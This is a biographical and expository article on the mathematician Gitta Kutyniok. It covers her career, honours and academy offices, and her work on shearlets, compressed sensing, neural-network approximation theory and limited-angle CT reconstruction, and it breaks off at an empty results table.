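# Gitta Kutyniok: from applied harmonic analysis to the mathematical foundations of artificial intelligence

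## What posts, honours and offices has Gitta Kutyniok held?

Gitta Kutyniok (born 1972) is a German applied mathematician who works on the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2020 she has held the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU). On 1 October 2026 she became a vice president of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, a learned society that traces its history to 1700. Kutyniok became known for her work in harmonic analysis, which studies functions by splitting them into simple building blocks such as waves. She helped develop shearlets, image building blocks that can align with edges, and worked on compressed sensing, a way of recovering certain signals from far fewer measurements than they have entries. Around 2015 she turned to the theory of deep learning,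 the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers.

### Paderborn, Giessen and the first American stays

Kutyniok went to school in Detmold, in north-western Germany, and began studying mathematics and computer science at the nearby University of Paderborn in October 1991. According to LMU Munich's *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok*, the most detailed record of her career, she received her Diploma in both subjects in March 1996. The Diploma, then the usual first degree in German science faculties, is roughly equivalent to a master's. She received her doctorate in mathematics in November 2000 for a dissertation on time-frequency analysis, supervised by Eberhard Kaniuth.

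From April 1996 she was also a *wissenschaftliche Assistentin* ("scientific assistant") at Paderborn. The post is salaried and fixed-term, and combines teaching with research towards the next qualification. Kutyniok won the mathematics and computer science faculty's Weierstraß Prize for outstanding teaching in 1998, two years before her doctorate, and the university's research prize in 2003.

In Germany, candidates for a full professorship traditionally had to complete the Habilitation, a qualification after the doctorate for which a faculty examines a further substantial body of research. Kutyniok moved to the University of Giessen in April 2004 and completed her Habilitation in mathematics there in June 2006, ten years after her Diploma. The university gave her its research prize the same year.

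By then she had spent long periods in the United States. She was a visiting assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta from August to December 2001. A fellowship from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of university research, later paid for a year abroad. She spent the first half, from October 2004, at Washington University in St. Louis, where Guido Weiss was her host, and the second half back in Atlanta with Christopher Heil. Peter Casazza, a specialist in frames (systems of building blocks that contain more elements than they need), invited her for seven shorter visits to the University of Missouri between 2002 and 2013.

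### Princeton, Stanford and Yale

In 2006 the DFG awarded Kutyniok a Heisenberg Fellowship, which supports researchers who are qualified for a full professorship but do not yet hold one. It gives them an income and the freedom to pursue their own research while they look for a chair. Kutyniok used the fellowship for three consecutive six-month stays at American universities.

The first, from April to September 2007, was at Princeton at the invitation of Ingrid Daubechies, who had constructed the families of wavelets (short, localised waves) that made wavelet methods practical on computers. From October 2007 to March 2008 Kutyniok was at Stanford with David Donoho, a statistician and one of the founders of compressed sensing. She spent the last six months at Yale with Ronald Coifman, a harmonic analyst who had worked on wavelets and then on the geometry of large data sets. All three had expertise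 useful for her later work on representing images efficiently.

The records differ on when this period began, one of several such discrepancies. The Giessen post ends in July 2007 in the European Academy of Sciences' shorter *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok*, but in March in the LMU Munich CV. March is more likely because both CVs list the Princeton stay as starting in April.

In Paderborn University's *A moment with... Professor Gitta Kutyniok*, a short questionnaire for a series on the university's women graduates, Kutyniok said that these stays particularly shaped her career because they gave her insight into new research fields and widened her international network. She put her time in the United States at about four years. The posts with dates add up to 35 months, so her figure presumably includes the many shorter visits. She advises young women who want a similar career to build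 an international network quickly and stay open to opportunities that "often arise quite by chance".

Donoho later invited Kutyniok to spend a month in 2009 at Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund on Long Island that trades on mathematical models, and a week at Stanford in 2010. Emmanuel Candès, another founder of compressed sensing, hosted her at Stanford for two months in 2012 and again in 2013 and 2017.

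### Osnabrück and Berlin

The fellowship ended in September 2008, and in October Kutyniok became full professor of applied analysis at the University of Osnabrück, where she led the Applied Analysis Group. She left after three years, cutting short a project on mathematical image analysis that had begun only in 2011. The project was part of a large DFG-funded centre for cell biology in Osnabrück.

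In October 2011 Kutyniok took up an Einstein Chair in mathematics at the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin. The Einstein Foundation, which the state of Berlin set up to support research in the city, uses these professorships to bring scientists there. According to the foundation's *Gitta Kutyniok*, her chair was meant to strengthen the Berlin Mathematical School, a joint graduate school, and Matheon, a DFG research centre for applied mathematics. She held it for nine years, longer than she has held any other post.

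Kutyniok took on more administrative work in Berlin. From 2014 to 2020 she was founding scientific director of BIMoS, a TU Berlin graduate school for research based on models and simulation. From 2015 she coordinated a Priority Programme on compressed sensing, through which the DFG funded many research groups over several years. In 2019 she became coordinator for the mathematics of data science in MATH+, the Berlin universities' joint research cluster. She was also a visiting professor at ETH Zürich in autumn 2014.

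Two appointments from the end of her time in Berlin show how far her work had moved towards computing. In May 2018 TU Berlin made her professor of computer science and electrical engineering "by courtesy", a title that a second department gives to a professor whose main post is in another department. A year later the University of Tromsø in Norway appointed her adjunct professor of machine learning, a part-time position.

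### The move to Munich

LMU Munich records five offers of professorships to Kutyniok between 2017 and 2020. RWTH Aachen and Paderborn, her own university, offered her full professorships in applied mathematics in 2017 and 2018 respectively. In 2020 she was offered a chair in "Mathematical Aspects of Data Science" at Warwick, a professorship of mathematics at Johns Hopkins, and the chair in Munich. Two of these three later offers were for data science or AI rather than applied mathematics. German academics usually list such offers among their honours, even when they decline them, because candidates are chosen through a selection process and can use an offer to renegotiate with their current university.

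Kutyniok chose Munich. A German chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is a full professorship with its own staff and budget. Bavaria created its AI chairs to draw AI researchers to its universities, as part of the Hightech Agenda, an investment programme that the state government announced in 2019. The programme financed around a thousand new professorships at the state's universities, about a hundred of them in AI, Kutyniok's new field.

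Her own appointment was *ad personam*, meaning that the university offered her the chair directly instead of advertising it. She told Paderborn University's alumni page that the appointment was one of the highlights of her career. She said she liked the pace of developments in AI, its importance for society, and living in Munich. She also praised the research environment at LMU and in the city generally, which she credited to the state's Hightech Agenda. An alumni page is an unlikely place for complaints, but her emphasis on the state's programme is specific enough to take seriously.

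### Prizes, fellowships and lectures

Kutyniok won her first national prize in 2007, when the DFG gave her the von Kaven Prize for outstanding work in mathematics. She was then in the first year of her Heisenberg Fellowship and did not yet have a chair. In 2013 she gave the Noether Lecture at the joint congress of the Austrian and German mathematical societies in Innsbruck.

Two fellowships from professional societies show the change of field most clearly. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM), the largest international society for applied mathematics, made her a Fellow in 2019. According to TU Berlin's *TU-Professorin Gitta Kutyniok wird SIAM-Fellow*, the fellowship honoured her contributions to applied harmonic analysis, compressed sensing and image processing, a list that does not include AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional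 body for electrical engineers, named her a Fellow in its class of 2024 for contributions to the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence in signal processing and communication. The IEEE limits each year's new Fellows to 0.1% of its voting members.

Kutyniok was an invited lecturer at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2022. The congress meets every four years, committees from across the discipline choose its speakers, and mathematicians value an invitation more than many prizes. She also gave a plenary talk at the European Congress of Mathematics in Portorož, Slovenia, in 2021 and was an invited speaker at the International Congress on Industrial and Applied Mathematics in 2023. The London Mathematical Society chose her for its invited lecture series in 2022. According to the European Academy of Sciences, she had given some 45 plenary lectures, 30 keynotes and 350 other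 invited talks by about 2023.

### The academies

The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences (BBAW), a learned society whose members elect new ones, elected Kutyniok in June 2016. Its announcement, *Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften wählt fünf neue Mitglieder* (2016), gives outstanding scientific achievement as the criterion and lists her as the only mathematician among the five new members. *Gitta Kutyniok*, the biography on the website of the journal IEEE Access, dates her election to 2017, but the academy's announcement confirms the earlier date.

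Kutyniok was the fifth woman in the academy's class for mathematics and natural sciences and, at 43, its youngest member, according to *Prof. Dr. Gitta Kutyniok new elected member of BBAW* from the Berlin research centre Matheon. The academy had about 360 members of all kinds at the time, 50 of them women. BBAW's *Prof. Dr. Gitta Kutyniok* (2016) singled out the development of shearlets as pioneering. It also said that she usually starts from a concrete problem in an application, develops mathematical theory for the algorithms that might solve it, and then takes the results back to the original problem.

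The academy expects its ordinary members to take an active part, according to BBAW's *Neue Akademiemitglieder* (2026). In the 2016 interview with Matheon, Kutyniok welcomed this and hoped in particular to join interdisciplinary projects, such as the academy's work on digital methods for the humanities.

Ten years later she reached its leadership. LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Gitta Kutyniok elected Vice President of BBAW* (2026) announced the election on 25 June 2026, with a term from 1 October. She serves alongside the president, the church historian Christoph Markschies, and a second vice president, the economist Dorothea Kübler. Her own group in Munich linked the office to its research. In LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Gitta Kutyniok Elected Vice President of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy* (2026), the group argued that AI touches medicine, law, philosophy and the social sciences as much as mathematics,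 and that an academy covering all of these is a good place to discuss it. The academy certainly has the breadth and the standing for that. MCML's *Gitta Kutyniok Appointed Vice President of BBAW* (2026) puts the number of Nobel Prize winners among its members, past and present, at 82. (MCML is the Munich Center for Machine Learning, a research centre to which Kutyniok belongs.)

The European Academy of Sciences elected Kutyniok a member in 2022. She became head of its Computational and Information Sciences Division in May 2025, according to LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Gitta Kutyniok elected Head of the Computational and Information Sciences* (2025). In April 2025 she received an invitation to join the National Academy of Artificial Intelligence. MCML's *Gitta Kutyniok Joins National Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributed the invitation to her work in harmonic analysis, compressed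 sensing and AI.

Kutyniok was most recently elected to acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, as MCML reported on 2 November 2026. Much of acatech's work is advising politicians and the public. Its members contribute to working groups and projects without pay, as acatech (2025) explained when it admitted 27 new members the previous autumn. Membership places Kutyniok, a mathematician, among people who mostly build things, and gives her a second academy through which to take part in public debate about technology.

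### Offices at the end of 2026

Kutyniok is also the main coordinator of a DFG Priority Programme on the theoretical foundations of deep learning, which runs from 2021 to 2027. She is LMU's director of relAI, a graduate school for reliable AI that LMU runs with the Technical University of Munich, whose director for the school is Stephan Günnemann. The school's current grant lasts until 2027. She is also one of the spokespersons of the AI-HUB, LMU's platform for research, teaching and transfer in AI and data science, and remains a principal investigator at MCML.

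Kutyniok also remains affiliated with the University of Tromsø and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the national agency for aerospace research, according to IEEE Access, where she sits on the editorial board. In 2023 she and colleagues founded a company, EcoLogic Computing.

Other positions that still appear in biographies have ended. Kutyniok was vice president-at-large of SIAM in 2022 and 2023; IEEE Access dates the start of her term to 2021, the year of the election. Her term as spokesperson of a research focus on "Next Generation AI" at LMU's Center for Advanced Studies ended in 2023. A joint Munich project on robotics for health care, which she led with the roboticist Sami Haddadin, had ended by 2025. Her Berlin offices all ended when she moved to Munich or soon afterwards.

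It is less certain whether Kutyniok still holds a few other roles. The European Academy of Sciences CV, from about 2023, lists eight journal editorships with no end date, including posts at *Applied and Computational Harmonic Analysis* and the *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science*. It also gives no end date for Kutyniok's posts as chair of two groups, one for signal and image processing (from 2012) and one for data science (from 2019), which Kutyniok founded within GAMM, the international association for applied mathematics and mechanics. Such posts usually rotate every few years, so other people may now hold some of them.

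## What are shearlets and compressed sensing, and what did Kutyniok contribute?

Time-frequency analysis, the subject of Kutyniok's dissertation, studies how the frequencies in a signal change over time. The Fourier transform, the oldest tool of harmonic analysis, writes a signal as a sum of pure waves. For a recording of a melody, it gives the strength of every pitch, but each wave runs through the whole recording, so the strengths alone don't show when each note is played. Time-frequency analysis instead uses short bursts, each made by shifting a smooth bump to a chosen moment and multiplying it by a wave of a chosen frequency. Comparing the signal with a burst gives a number, called a coefficient, that measures how much of that frequency the signal contains around that moment.

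Her later work on images follows the same pattern. A few simple operations turn one generating function into a large family of building blocks, and each block has a coefficient. The aim is to need as few blocks as possible. A signal is sparse in a family if a few non-zero coefficients describe it. In the workshop abstract *Applied Harmonic Analysis meets Compressed Sensing*, Kutyniok says that developing families that make particular kinds of signal sparse is a main focus of her field.

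### Wavelets, points and edges

Wavelets are shifted and shrunken copies of a single short wave. Where a signal is smooth, the coefficients of the small wavelets are close to zero. A sudden jump in a one-dimensional signal affects only a handful of wavelets at each scale, so a few coefficients are enough to approximate the signal well.

In an image, however, the jumps lie along curves. In *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations*, Kutyniok, Lemvig and Lim (2011) work out how this affects wavelet approximation of a very simple image, a white disc on a black background. At scale j, each wavelet covers a square of side about 2⁻ʲ, so the edge of the disc crosses about 2ʲ of them. Each crossing produces a coefficient of size about 2⁻ʲ, so the nth largest coefficient is about 1/n. Keeping only the N largest coefficients gives an N-term approximation. Its squared error is the sum of 1/n² over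 the discarded terms, or about 1/N. Fourier waves give a larger squared error, about 1/√N.

Wavelets represent curves inefficiently because they are equally wide in every direction. It takes many more small squares to cover a curve than thin strips laid along it.

To compare families of building blocks fairly, mathematicians use a standard class of images called cartoon-like images. Each consists of two smooth regions in the unit square, separated by a smooth closed curve. It has the form f = f₀ + f₁χ_B, where χ_B equals 1 inside the region B and 0 outside. The brightness functions f₀ and f₁ and the boundary of B must be twice continuously differentiable, and the boundary may not bend too sharply.

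Donoho proved that for this class the squared error cannot in general fall faster than N⁻², provided the nth block is chosen from a list whose length grows at most polynomially with n. Without this restriction, the list could contain a close copy of every possible image. A single block would then be enough, but the list would be too long to search.

### How to build a shearlet

Near the point where they touch, a smooth curve departs from its tangent by roughly the square of the distance from that point. A strip of length ℓ therefore fits the curve best if its width is about ℓ². The matrix A = diag(a, √a) produces these proportions by scaling one direction by a and the other by √a, which is called parabolic scaling. The strip is 1/100 wide and 1/10 long when a = 1/100, and 1/10,000 wide and 1/100 long when a = 1/10,000, so smaller strips are thinner relative to their length.

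The needle must also point along the edge. A shear by s, given by the matrix B with rows (1, −s) and (0, 1), slides each horizontal layer of the plane sideways in proportion to its height, as one might push a deck of cards into a slant. This tilts an upright needle. A shift by t then moves it to the right place. Together the three operations turn one function ψ into the whole family of shearlets:

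ψₐₛₜ(x) = a^(−3/4) · ψ(A⁻¹B⁻¹(x − t))

The factor a^(−3/4) keeps the function's energy the same at every scale. The shearlet transform of an image consists of its coefficients for all values of a, s and t.

Curvelets, which Candès and Donoho introduced in their optimal form in 2004, have the same parabolic proportions as shearlets but change direction by rotation instead of shearing. Rotating a pixel grid generally moves its points off the grid. A shear by a whole number maps the grid onto itself, so the same shearlet construction works for both continuous functions and digital images. In *Compactly Supported Shearlets are Optimally Sparse* (2010), Kutyniok and Lim present this as the distinctive advantage of shearlets.

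However, no finite shear can make an upright needle horizontal, and very large shears treat directions unequally. Practical systems therefore limit the shear and add a second set of shearlets with the two axes swapped, plus some broad blocks for the coarse content of the image.

Kutyniok and Wang-Q Lim developed shearlets with Demetrio Labate and Guido Weiss, Kutyniok's host in St. Louis, in a 2005 paper. In 2006, Kanghui Guo and Labate proved that shearlets approximate cartoon-like images almost optimally, with a proof that closely followed the one for curvelets. Curvelets had already reached the same approximation rate, but shearlets have a simpler structure that suits computation.

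### What the approximation rates mean

A rough count shows why needle-shaped elements do better than square ones. At scale j a shearlet is about 2^(−j/2) long, so about 2^(j/2) well-aligned shearlets cover the edge. Each has a coefficient of about 2^(−3j/4), which makes the nth largest coefficient about n^(−3/2). If we keep the N largest coefficients, the sum of the squares of the rest is about N⁻², the best possible rate. The full proof must account for every shearlet that touches the edge, including the badly aligned ones, and Kutyniok and Lim obtain N⁻²(log N)³.

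| Building blocks | Squared error with N terms | Value at N = 10,000, constants set to one |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier waves | N^(−1/2) | 10⁻² |
| Wavelets | N⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Curvelets and shearlets (proved upper bound) | N⁻²(log N)³ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Best possible | N⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |

Specialists usually treat the logarithm as negligible and call the result "almost optimal". That is fair as N grows without limit, but at N = 10,000 the factor (log N)³ is about 780. The shearlet bound is then about 13 times smaller than the wavelet figure, while the ideal rate would make it 10,000 times smaller. Below about N = 94, the shearlet bound is mostly larger than the wavelet figure. These comparisons set the constants to one, which is not their true value, so they illustrate only how the rates change with N.

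Kutyniok and Lim found a proof for compactly supported shearlets, which are exactly zero outside a small region. The earlier proofs for curvelets and shearlets covered only band-limited functions, which contain a limited range of frequencies and therefore spread, however faintly, over the whole plane. Those proofs did not extend to compactly supported functions, which locate an edge more precisely and allow faster algorithms. For the new proof, Kutyniok and Lim cut the image into small squares and treated the shearlets that meet the edge separately from those that lie entirely in a smooth region. However, the known constructions of tight frames, which use the same functions to analyse an image and to rebuild it, do not work for compactly supported shearlets.

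The theory also extends to three dimensions, where boundaries can be surfaces as well as curves. Kutyniok and colleagues give N⁻¹ as the best possible rate and show that shearlets achieve it up to a logarithmic factor. The rate for wavelets is N^(−1/2).

The group wrote software called ShearLab for practical use. A 2016 paper by Kutyniok, Lim and Rafael Reisenhofer describes its three-dimensional version, which computes digital transforms with compactly supported shearlets.

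### Finding edges and their directions

Wavelet coefficients can show where an image has an edge, but not which way the edge runs. Kutyniok and Labate proved in *Resolution of the Wavefront Set using Continuous Shearlets* (2006) that shearlet coefficients show both. The wavefront set of an image consists of all pairs of a position and a direction in which the image fails to be smooth. At an edge, this direction is perpendicular to the edge.

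The proof depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink as a approaches zero. For a disc, they shrink like a^(3/4) when the position t lies on the disc's edge and the shear s matches the direction perpendicular to the edge there. For every other combination of t and s, they shrink faster than every power of a. For an isolated bright point, the coefficients at that point are large for every s, because a point has no preferred direction. Kutyniok and Labate proved that for all images, including idealised ones with infinitely bright points or lines, the wavefront set is exactly the set of pairs (t, s) for which the coefficients do not shrink faster than every power of a.

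Candès and Donoho had already shown the same for curvelets, and Kutyniok and Labate adapted several of their ideas. The constructions again differ, since the curvelet transform needs infinitely many generating functions. Kutyniok later combined shearlets with neural networks in tomography, where it was useful to know which edges a set of measurements can capture.

### Separating points from curves

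Astronomers would like to split maps of the matter in the universe into two images, one of dense clusters, which look like points, and one of long filaments, which look like curves. The astronomer Jean-Luc Starck and collaborators had obtained convincing separations in numerical experiments, although the task looks impossible because only the sum of the two images is known. In *Microlocal Analysis of the Geometric Separation Problem*, Donoho and Kutyniok (2010) set out to explain why the separations worked.

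Their method describes the pointlike part of the image with wavelets and the curvelike part with curvelets. It splits the image so that the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, called the ℓ₁ norm, is as small as possible. A point needs few wavelets but many curvelets, because it has no direction. The reverse is true of a curve, so putting either structure in the wrong part raises the sum.

Donoho and Kutyniok gave the points and the curve similar energy at every scale, so that filtering out coarse or fine detail could not separate them. They proved that the relative error of the separation tends to zero as the scale becomes finer. The central quantity in the proof, which they called cluster coherence, measures how closely a single wavelet can resemble the whole group of curvelets that follow the curve, and vice versa. This resemblance becomes very small at fine scales.

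The theorem does not give the error for an image of a particular resolution, and it holds only when the noise is sufficiently small. The same result holds with shearlets in place of curvelets. In *Geometric Separation by Single-Pass Alternating Thresholding*, Kutyniok (2012) studied a method that needs less computation and keeps only coefficients above a chosen size. This method also separates the two parts at fine scales.

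### Compressed sensing

The same ℓ₁ norm is central to compressed sensing. Suppose a signal x has n entries, of which only k are non-zero, but nobody knows which ones. A device takes m measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries, with m much smaller than n. In matrix form, the measurements are y = Ax. Infinitely many signals fit the data, and the task is to find the sparse one.

Trying every possible set of non-zero entries would take far too long. Compressed sensing solves an easier problem instead:

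minimise ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| subject to Ax = y

A small example shows why this favours sparse answers. If the only measurement is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is (0, 1), which has a single non-zero entry. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives (0.4, 0.8), where both entries are non-zero.

For large signals, the method works if the measurements approximately preserve the length of every sparse vector, because two different sparse signals then cannot produce nearly the same data. In her survey *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, Kutyniok (2012) explains that random matrices have this property with high probability once m is of order k log(n/k), and that this order is the best possible. For n = 10,000 and k = 100, the expression equals about 460, less than 5% of the signal's length. The first notable construction without randomness needed m of order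 k², which in this example is 10,000, the full length of the signal. A later one improved on k² only slightly.

The actual number of measurements also depends on the constant factor. *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candès, Romberg and Tao, 2004) uses randomly chosen frequencies of the signal as measurements. The constant proved in the paper would require more than 27,000 measurements for this example, which is more than the signal has entries. But in the paper's experiments, on signals with a few hundred to a few thousand entries, the method succeeded more than 90% of the time with at least eight measurements per non-zero entry. If that ratio still holds at n = 10,000, this example would need about 800 measurements.

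In their best-known experiment, Candès and colleagues took a standard test image for medical scanners and kept frequency samples along only 22 lines. The usual method, which sets the missing frequencies to zero, gave an image with severe artefacts. They recovered the original exactly by choosing, from all the images that fit the data, the one with the smallest total of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

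### Founders and contributors

Kutyniok was not a founder of compressed sensing. In her survey, she credits the start of the field to two 2006 papers, one by Donoho and one by Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao. She also traces the idea to earlier work. Donoho, Scott Chen and Michael Saunders had proposed ℓ₁ minimisation for finding sparse solutions. Donoho and Xiaoming Huo had shown that it can separate a few spikes from a few pure waves, a problem that Kutyniok regards as the birth of compressed sensing. Candès and Romberg (2006), in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, then showed how the number of measurements needed depends on incoherence, which is high when every measurement mixes all the entries of the signal fairly evenly.

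Kutyniok's contribution was to connect these results with harmonic analysis. The clearest example is the separation of points from curves, which extends the argument about spikes and waves to geometric shapes in continuous images. She also helped make the field accessible. She and the engineer Yonina Eldar edited *Compressed Sensing: Theory and Applications* (Cambridge University Press, 2012) and wrote its introductory chapter with Mark Davenport and Marco Duarte. Ulm University's course page *Compressed Sensing* recommends the chapter to students as an overview.

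Her largest role was coordinating the DFG's Priority Programme 1798, "Compressed Sensing in Information Processing". The DFG's Senate established it in April 2014, with two three-year funding periods, according to RWTH Aachen. Kutyniok ran it with the Aachen engineer Rudolf Mathar until July 2019 and then with the mathematician Holger Rauhut, according to the DFG's *Coordination Funds*.

The programme emphasised applications and encouraged engineers and mathematicians to apply in pairs. DFG's *SPP 1798* gives its term as 2015 to 2023 and lists 19 research projects, on subjects including body scanners, radar, the measurement of sound fields and the imaging of magnetic nanoparticles. Kutyniok took part in one on mobile-phone base stations with very many antennas. Only one project has neural networks in its title. *Compressed sensing in information processing*, edited by Kutyniok, Rauhut and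 Kunsch, presents the programme's main results. According to LMU Munich, Kutyniok also mentored Teraki, a start-up project that applied compressed sensing to networked devices, in 2015 and 2016.

### The limits of hand-made building blocks

Unlike many photographs, a cartoon-like image has no noise, blur or texture such as grass, hair or fabric. Kutyniok and colleagues describe the model as a compromise between realism and simplicity. Later versions allow corners and rougher edges, and Kutyniok also studied how to separate cartoon-like content from texture. But the optimality theorem still applies only to images in the model, and only as N grows without limit. A digital photograph has a fixed number of pixels, so it has no detail below a certain size.

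In her 2012 survey, Kutyniok noted that an algorithm can learn its building blocks from example images and so achieve greater sparsity than a fixed family such as shearlets. She objected that there were almost no proofs that such algorithms converge, and that the learned blocks lacked the mathematical structure needed for fast computation.

Neural networks took this approach much further, and the objections did not prevent their use in practice. Trained networks have largely replaced wavelets and shearlets for removing noise from images, enlarging them and filling in missing parts. Manufacturers of medical scanners also sell reconstruction software that uses neural networks. Networks learn texture and anatomy from examples, whereas a shearlet system contains only the assumption that images have smooth edges. Compressed sensing has lasted better because its central finding concerns the measurements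 as well as the reconstruction. Fast magnetic resonance imaging still relies on taking far fewer measurements than the image has pixels, even when a network then produces the image.

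## How did Kutyniok move from image analysis to the theory of deep learning?

Kutyniok entered machine learning in 2015, according to the biographical note in *Compressed sensing in information processing*, a 2022 volume she edited with colleagues. The note describes her aim as building a theoretical foundation for deep learning, including its use within mathematics. Three years before entering the field, she had objected that methods with learned building blocks came with almost no proofs.

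In interviews she has said more about what she wants from the field than about why she entered it when she did. In October 2018 she told the Einstein Foundation that the key question was how best to choose between or combine the abundance of traditional mathematical methods and new ones such as deep neural networks. She also wanted to help make the new methods safe and transparent. At the time she was a consultant to the video coding and machine learning department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. In LMU's *Understanding how machines learn* (2021), she called the effectiveness of deep learning a mystery and pointed out that nobody had an error estimate for neural networks.

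### Neural networks and four questions about them

A neural network is a function built from two kinds of step. An affine map T multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, called weights, and adds a fixed vector. A simple non-linear function ρ, the activation function, then acts on each entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ρ(x) = max(0, x). A network with L layers alternates the two:

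Φ(x) = T_L ρ(T_(L−1) ρ(… ρ(T₁(x))))

Without ρ, the chain would reduce to a single affine map. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match known examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, picks a few examples at random, computes a small change to the weights that would reduce the error on them, makes that change and repeats.

In *The Mathematics of Deep Learning*, Kutyniok (2020) divided the theory into four questions. Expressivity concerns which functions a network of a given size and design can represent or approximate. Learning concerns why training finds good weights even though it could get stuck in one of the error's many local minima. Generalisation concerns how well a trained network performs on data it was not trained on. Interpretability, which she now usually calls explainability, concerns which parts of an input led a trained network to its decision.

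The first three correspond to a formula. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, the survey based on her lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, bounds the error of a trained network by a sum:

total error ≤ approximation error + optimisation error + generalisation error

The approximation error is the error that even the best network of the chosen design would make. The optimisation error is the amount by which training misses the best possible fit to the examples. The generalisation error is the gap between performance on the examples and performance on all possible inputs. Expressivity, which governs the approximation error, was a natural starting point for Kutyniok because the tools she had used on shearlets apply to it almost directly.

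### How many weights does a network need?

Her best-known theorem on expressivity comes from *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which she wrote with Bölcskei, Grohs and Philipp Petersen, then a member of her Berlin group. It was published in a journal in 2019. The four measured the size of a network by M, its number of non-zero connection weights, and asked how large M must be for networks to approximate every function in a given class to within an error ε.

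Their lower bound treats a network as a compressed file. If each weight takes up a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), a network with M weights, including the record of which units are connected, fits in roughly M · log M · log(1/ε) bits. The file is enough to rebuild the network and so recover the function to within ε. Information theory sets a minimum length for such a file, which for cartoon-like images grows roughly like 1/ε. A network with far fewer than 1/ε weights would produce a file shorter than this minimum, so M must grow at least about that fast. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about ten times as many weights, up to logarithmic factors.

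The limit on bits is essential. An earlier theorem shows that, with an unusual activation function, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. For functions of two variables, 117 connections are enough. Such a network stores the information in enormous weights, so Bölcskei and colleagues allow the weights to grow only polynomially with M. Donoho's restriction on the list of building blocks serves the same purpose in the theory of shearlets.

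They then showed how to reach the bound by building shearlets out of small networks. With the ReLU ρ, t(x) = ρ(x) − 2ρ(x − 1) + ρ(x − 2) is a hat function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. In two dimensions, ρ(t(x₁) + t(x₂) − 1) is a bump around the point (1, 1) and zero elsewhere. The proof uses a smoothed ReLU, which makes the bump smooth. Adding and subtracting seven shifted copies of the bump gives the oscillation that a shearlet needs.

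Every other shearlet is a stretched, sheared and shifted copy of this one. These operations are affine, so the first layer of the small network can absorb them, and each shearlet needs the same fixed number of weights. A larger network can imitate an approximation with N shearlets by running N small networks in parallel and adding their outputs, with the shearlet coefficients as the weights of the last layer. Its number of weights is proportional to N, and its error is at most twice that of the shearlet approximation.

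The rates in the paper are for the error norm, whereas the shearlet rates given earlier are for its square. The best possible squared error of N⁻² therefore corresponds to an error of M⁻¹ here. Networks achieve M^(−1+δ) for every δ > 0, which is arbitrarily close to M⁻¹. The same argument works for wavelets, curvelets and any other system made by affine changes to one function. Ronald Coifman, Kutyniok's host at Yale, and two colleagues had proved a similar result for certain wavelets. The new theorem covers all these systems, so a single type of network matches each system on the functions that suit that system best.

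### Does training find such networks?

The theorem guarantees only that a good network exists. Its proof starts from the shearlet coefficients of the image, while a training algorithm has only samples. The theorem also does not explain why practical networks have dozens or hundreds of layers, since three are enough for this construction with the smoothed ReLU.

Bölcskei and colleagues therefore tested ordinary training on two functions of two variables. They fixed a design of parallel subnetworks based on the bump above, with the plain ReLU, and trained versions of different sizes by stochastic gradient descent. For the first function, which jumped along a straight line, the error fell faster than exponentially as the number of connections grew, and the trained subnetworks lined up with the jump.

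The second function jumped along a curve, as cartoon-like images do, and plain training did not come close to the optimal rate of M⁻¹. They reached roughly that rate only by adding a procedure based on the ℓ₁ principle that underlies compressed sensing. They trained a large network with about 10,000 connections, used the Lasso, a regression method with an ℓ₁ penalty, to find sparse weights for the last layer, and kept only the subnetworks with the largest weights. The paper's abstract reports that standard stochastic gradient descent gives close-to-optimal rates, which overstates the result for the curved case.

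The selected subnetworks did behave like shearlets. The ones covering large areas reproduced the smooth parts of the function, and the smallest ones clustered along the jump. Training had produced something like the right building blocks, but too many of them.

### Learning the Invisible

Kutyniok combined shearlets and networks more directly in computed tomography (CT). A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body along many lines and measures how much each ray weakens. Reconstructing a slice of the body from these measurements is an inverse problem, which means inferring an object from indirect measurements of it. In some settings, such as dental and breast imaging, the scanner cannot go all the way round, so measurements from a range of angles are missing.

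The missing angles determine which edges are lost. An edge shows up clearly in the data only if some measured ray is tangent to it. All other edges are invisible, and their directions are known in advance because they depend only on the scanner's geometry. Shearlets can separate visible from invisible edges because each shearlet has a direction.

For *Learning The Invisible* (2018), Bubba, Kutyniok and colleagues first planned to write a rule by hand for completing the missing edges. The rule was intuitive but surprisingly difficult to express mathematically, so they trained a network instead.

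Their method has three steps. The first step is to find a nonnegative image that fits the measurements and whose shearlet coefficients have a small weighted ℓ₁ norm. This recovers the visible coefficients well and leaves the invisible ones close to zero. In the second step, a 40-layer network called PhantomNet receives all the coefficients and estimates the invisible ones. The third step combines these estimates with the visible coefficients from the first step, which the network never alters, and turns them back into an image.

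Bubba and colleagues tested the method on two sets of simulated measurements. One came from 2,000 artificial images of ellipses, of which they kept 200 for testing. The other came from abdominal scans of ten patients, provided by the Mayo Clinic. They trained on nine patients (2,134 slices) and tested on the tenth (244 slices). The table gives the average relative error, which is the norm of the difference from the true image divided by the norm of the true image.

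| Method | Ellipses, 80° missing | Abdomen, 60° missing | Abdomen, 30° missing |
|---|---|---|---|
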